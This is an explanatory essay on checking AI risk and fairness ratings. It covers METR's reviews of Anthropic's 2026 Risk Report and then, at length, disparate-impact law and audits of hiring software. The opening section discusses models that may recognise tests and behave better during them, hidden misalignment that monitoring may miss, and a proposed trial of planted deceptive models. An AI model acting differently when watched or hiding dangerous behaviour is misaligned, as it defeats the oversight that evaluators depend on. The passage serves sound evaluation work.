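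Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For instance, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment, so it is helping to judge itself.

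METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

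They were much less satisfied with the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A rating can therefore be correct even though the method behind it is poor. A thermometer stuck at 5°C is right on a cold day. How much a reassuring result is worth depends on how often the method would give the same result if the risk were high:

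P(high | "low") = P("low" | high) × P(high) / P("low")

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of high risk is 10% and that the method gives a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also gives a "low" rating 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" rating reduces the chance of high risk only to 8.6%. If it makes that mistake just 10% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the chance to 1.2%. METR is unsure which case is closer to the truth.

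Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

METR has also disputed Anthropic's account of another danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for this risk. By August the rating was "low". In November, METR agreed with that rating in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold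 for automated AI research since the previous report. It may have had good reasons, but the change shows why outsiders need to check both the verdict and the definition.

### What would make a developer's definition credible

Anthropic won't publish everything, although that would be the simplest check. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. In October 2026, Anthropic instead began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions.

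For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had high access and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. Even the evaluators, who saw the redacted evidence, were unsure because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

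Trust then shifts from the company to the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The new terms, which appeared a month after the essay, answer part of the complaint by removing the veto, but METR can still only publish a criticism, not make Anthropic act on it. An audit required by law would be harder for a company to end.

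METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it is independent, but several evaluators that do not depend on the same company for access would be better. Comparing companies would also help, because each company has a harder time choosing the definition that suits it when an evaluator applies one definition to all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

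Access also can't replace a good test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Outsiders testing for political bias can already get much of what they need from published prompts and instructions, and they could add human graders from different parties.

For catastrophic risk, the most useful addition would be a trial of the methods. Outside researchers could train some models to hide dangerous behaviour, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask the company to identify them without telling it how many there were. Anthropic already cites its own experience with adversarially designed training as evidence, but a trial that outsiders designed and scored would be more convincing. Success would not prove that the company's models were safe, because the planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones.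 But if the company missed most of the planted flaws, its "low" ratings would deserve little weight.

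## Should the law fix the measure?

Outsiders can't make a company take part in such a trial unless a law or a contract requires it. Lawmakers could go further and choose the measure of fairness. They have more authority than a data scientist to settle a dispute about values, because voters can replace them and courts must explain how they apply the laws. A legal measure also binds every company, so a seller can't pick the formula that makes its own product look good, and buyers can compare products.

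The drawback of fixing a measure in law is that it has to be simple enough for thousands of employers to apply, and people can come to treat a simple number as fairness itself. Selbst and colleagues saw this happen when computer scientists turned the American "80% rule" into a definition of disparate impact. The rule is almost fifty years old, so there is plenty of experience to judge it by.

### The four-fifths rule

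In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American law against discrimination at work, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines cover tests and other methods of choosing staff, which now include hiring software. They compare groups by what is now called the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

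A ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The rule is a looser version of demographic parity, which would require a ratio of 1.

A low ratio does not decide a case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, workers who sue must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

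Under the guidelines, the employer's main defence is a validation study. The study can show that scores predict job performance, that the test's content represents the job, or that the test measures a characteristic the job requires (construct validity). The ratio is crude, but using it this way is reasonable because it only determines when an employer has to produce evidence of validity.

The four-fifths rule is crude. Suppose 90% of women and 96% of men pass an online test. The impact ratio is 90/96, or 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold, but women are two and a half times as likely to fail (10% compared with 4%). The women's pass rate could drop to 76.8%, making them 5.8 times as likely to fail as men, before the ratio reached 0.8. The rule is much stricter when few people pass. If an employer hires 1% of women and 1.5% of men, the ratio is 0.67, although the rejection rates, 99% and 98.5%,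 are almost the same.

Small numbers cause a different problem. If an employer hires four of eight men and three of eight women, the ratio is 0.75. One more woman would raise it to 1. Investigators therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the other group's rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A gap counts as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. For the eight men and eight women, z is only 0.5.

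The test reduces false alarms but can miss real discrimination. If an employer selects 9 of 15 white applicants and 5 of 15 black applicants, the ratio is 0.56, but z is about 1.5, so the gap isn't statistically significant. The same rates among ten times as many applicants would give a z of 4.6. Discrimination by small employers is therefore hard to detect with statistics.

### New York City's audits

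New York City applied the impact ratio directly to hiring software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

If the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

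The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help somebody sue. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the scores predict job performance. The law takes the ratio from the 1978 guidelines but doesn't require the validation study that a low ratio was meant to trigger.

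The law also leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and an employer can conclude that its tool does neither. Somebody who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. In a 2024 study cited by Bommasani and colleagues, researchers called this situation "null compliance". They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. An employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

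### A tool that passes overall and fails for particular jobs

The company pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues data that few outsiders see, the records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, altruism and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from people chosen at random from its database. The model recommended applicants whose play resembled that of the employees. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

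Earlier research by pymetrics had combined all the applications and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under American law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined the data, but a different one when they examined each position separately:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions combined | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
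| Impact ratio, all positions combined | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions they tested. Without that correction, the figures would be 8.5% for Asian applicants and 17.6% for black applicants. The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended these candidates at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

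Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the difference to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
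| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bana said they found roughly this pattern. The paper's figures suggest something slightly different, since hardly any positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Combining the data seems mostly to have diluted the positions that had an adverse impact with ordinary ones, rather than cancelled out opposite biases.

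American guidelines apply to each job separately, so the position-level figures are the relevant ones. New York's official guidance, however, appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from different employers. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require results for each position. That would be an improvement, but it would bring back the small-sample problem. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and could test for adverse impact on black applicants in only 772 of 1,746 positions. A sensible audit would report both the merged and position-level figures and state how many positions were too small to test.

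The findings don't show that anyone broke the law. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models identified good employees, whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, or how employers used the recommendations. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, and other vendors' tools may behave differently. But a check before release is evidently not enough, since these findings concern pymetrics, which tries to remove bias from each model before releasing it. Outside researchers it had funded found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained in this way.

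An impact ratio also can't detect some kinds of unfairness. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, more than would happen if each position's model made independent decisions. If this happened equally often in every group, all the ratios would still be 1.

Auditing the software alone can also be misleading, because small gaps at each stage of hiring compound. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment instead of examining one algorithm. If the impact ratio is 0.90 when software screens applicants and 0.85 when managers interview those who remain, both stages pass, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, which fails.

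### The Justice Department's case against disparate impact

While researchers were asking for stricter measurement, the US government was abandoning the legal theory that gives the measurement legal force. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), published on 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

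The lawyers start from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. They say that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who can be sued over unequal results will be tempted to adjust the results by race. Their main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The government may not order employers to discriminate by race, and the lawyers argue that it also may not pressure them to do so.

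They do not want to strike down the statute. They propose to read it as a way of detecting intentional discrimination, much as the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act earlier in 2026. If an employer refuses an alternative test that works just as well and costs no more, the refusal suggests a bad motive. If the alternative is worse or more expensive, the employer has an innocent reason to refuse it. On this reading:

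- An employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and practices such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
- Workers must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- Workers must also identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost, and has less impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel is especially critical of the validation requirements. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study showing that scores predict performance, 19 for one based on a test's content and 25 for one on construct validity. The office argues that these demands far exceed what the statute requires and push employers towards balancing the numbers, which is easier.

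### The case for keeping it

Opponents answer that the lawyers have misdescribed the law. The National Women's Law Center (2026), in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion*, stresses that a disparity alone has never been enough for workers to win a case, and that removing a practice the employer can't justify helps people of every race. A rule against hiring people with poor credit may exclude more black applicants than white ones, but it also excludes white applicants who could do the job.

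The statute's history also supports the opponents. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer's diploma and test requirements even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required employers to prove their justification, a burden the Supreme Court had put on workers. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in *Griggs*, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

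In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson add that the government offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They find that the statute neither requires racial proportionality nor conflicts with the Constitution.

The opponents seem to have the better reading of the text. It would be odd for Congress to require "business necessity" and mean only that a practice is convenient or helpful. But the worry about incentives deserves an answer, since the US employment service once ranked people only within their own ethnic group. New Haven's decision to discard the results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that it broke the existing law. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the city felt enough pressure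 to discard them anyway.

An employer that can validate its test at reasonable cost may find a low impact ratio a nuisance, but has no reason to adjust anyone's result by race. If validation is too difficult or expensive for most employers, the ratio starts to work like a quota, even if that was not the intent. This is a reason to make validation simpler. Presuming that tests are valid goes much further, and would remove one of the few legal reasons a company has to find out whether its hiring tool measures anything useful.

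### What the agencies have done

The opinion did not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue, and an employer who relied on the opinion could lose in court. In one pending case, Derek Mobley, a black job seeker, claims that software from Workday helped exclude him from more than 100 jobs. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

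Federal enforcement has nevertheless shrunk quickly. On 23 July, the Education Department removed disparate impact provisions from its rules on race discrimination in schools (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Officials had used the standard to examine school discipline, since black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled. The department said the old rules had pushed schools into racial balancing. Civil rights groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit. The change took effect immediately, without public comment.

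In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, also abandoned disparate impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency's reasons are that cases without specific discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race.

In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw what Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes as decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid discriminating inadvertently. These are very probably the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, because the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda lists them for rescission. The proposal does not itself repeal them. The EEOC has already withdrawn other documents, including its guidance on arrest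 and conviction records and, on 6 July, its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action.

Repealing the four-fifths rule would matter less in court than it might seem, because the rule was never binding law like Title VII itself. The EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. But employers would lose the official threshold for deciding when to look more closely at a test.

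### Europe's requirement without a number

The European Union's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach. It classes AI systems for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk. Providers must examine the systems' data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The act doesn't name a fairness metric or set a threshold.

| Rule | What somebody must examine | Pass mark | What follows from a bad result |
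|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (US) | Selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group | Generally a ratio of 0.8 | The employer must justify the practice |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | None | The employer publishes it |
| AI Act (EU) | Possible biases in the data | None in the act | The provider must act to prevent or reduce the bias |

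The law leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. Companies don't have to follow them, but one that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In practice, a committee could therefore settle questions that the legislature left open, such as which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate.

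Leaving the measure to a standards committee avoids fixing one formula in law, and a committee can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend an act. But it also gives up part of the argument for using law, because few voters know who sits on a standards committee, and job applicants have less time and money than software companies to take part in its meetings. A good compromise would be for the legislature to decide which harms matter most and for the committee to work out how to measure them.

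The timetable has also been uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues give the original act's start date, 2 August 2026, for the duties on high-risk hiring systems. But because the standards were running late, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties to December 2027 at the latest.

### Testing a legal measure

A law that requires an impact ratio will probably improve impact ratios. To find out whether it also makes hiring fairer, researchers need outcomes the law doesn't cover, such as who finally gets the job, how well they do it a year later, and whether people from disadvantaged groups keep applying. If the ratios rise and none of these outcomes improve, employers have learned to raise the ratios without making hiring fairer.

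Regulators could learn more by auditing randomly chosen employers and comparing them with the rest a few years later. They would first need a list of all employers that use such tools, which would also solve New York's problem of null compliance. They could then ask questions like those in Ragnedda and Ruiu's power test, such as who can get a decision corrected, to find out whether applicants gained anything besides a published figure.

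The Justice Department's claim about incentives can also be tested. If employers adjust their results to avoid lawsuits, unusually many impact ratios should fall just above 0.8. Such a cluster could also form because employers had replaced bad tests with better ones, so investigators would have to check whether the employers had applied different cut-offs to different races. The more such cases they found, the more the evidence would favor the Office of Legal Counsel over Kim and Johnson.

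The American retreat could serve as an experiment, since federal enforcement is falling while some states and cities keep their own rules, but the data needed to study it may disappear first. In July, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that large employers have filed since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that the reports are a burden and may encourage discrimination. DirectEmployers (2026) reminded companies that the Uniform Guidelines would still require them to keep enough demographic data to assess disparate impact, but those guidelines are now also under threat. Researchers would then depend even more on vendors that volunteer their records, as pymetrics did. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing records, and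 want legislators to consider requiring access.
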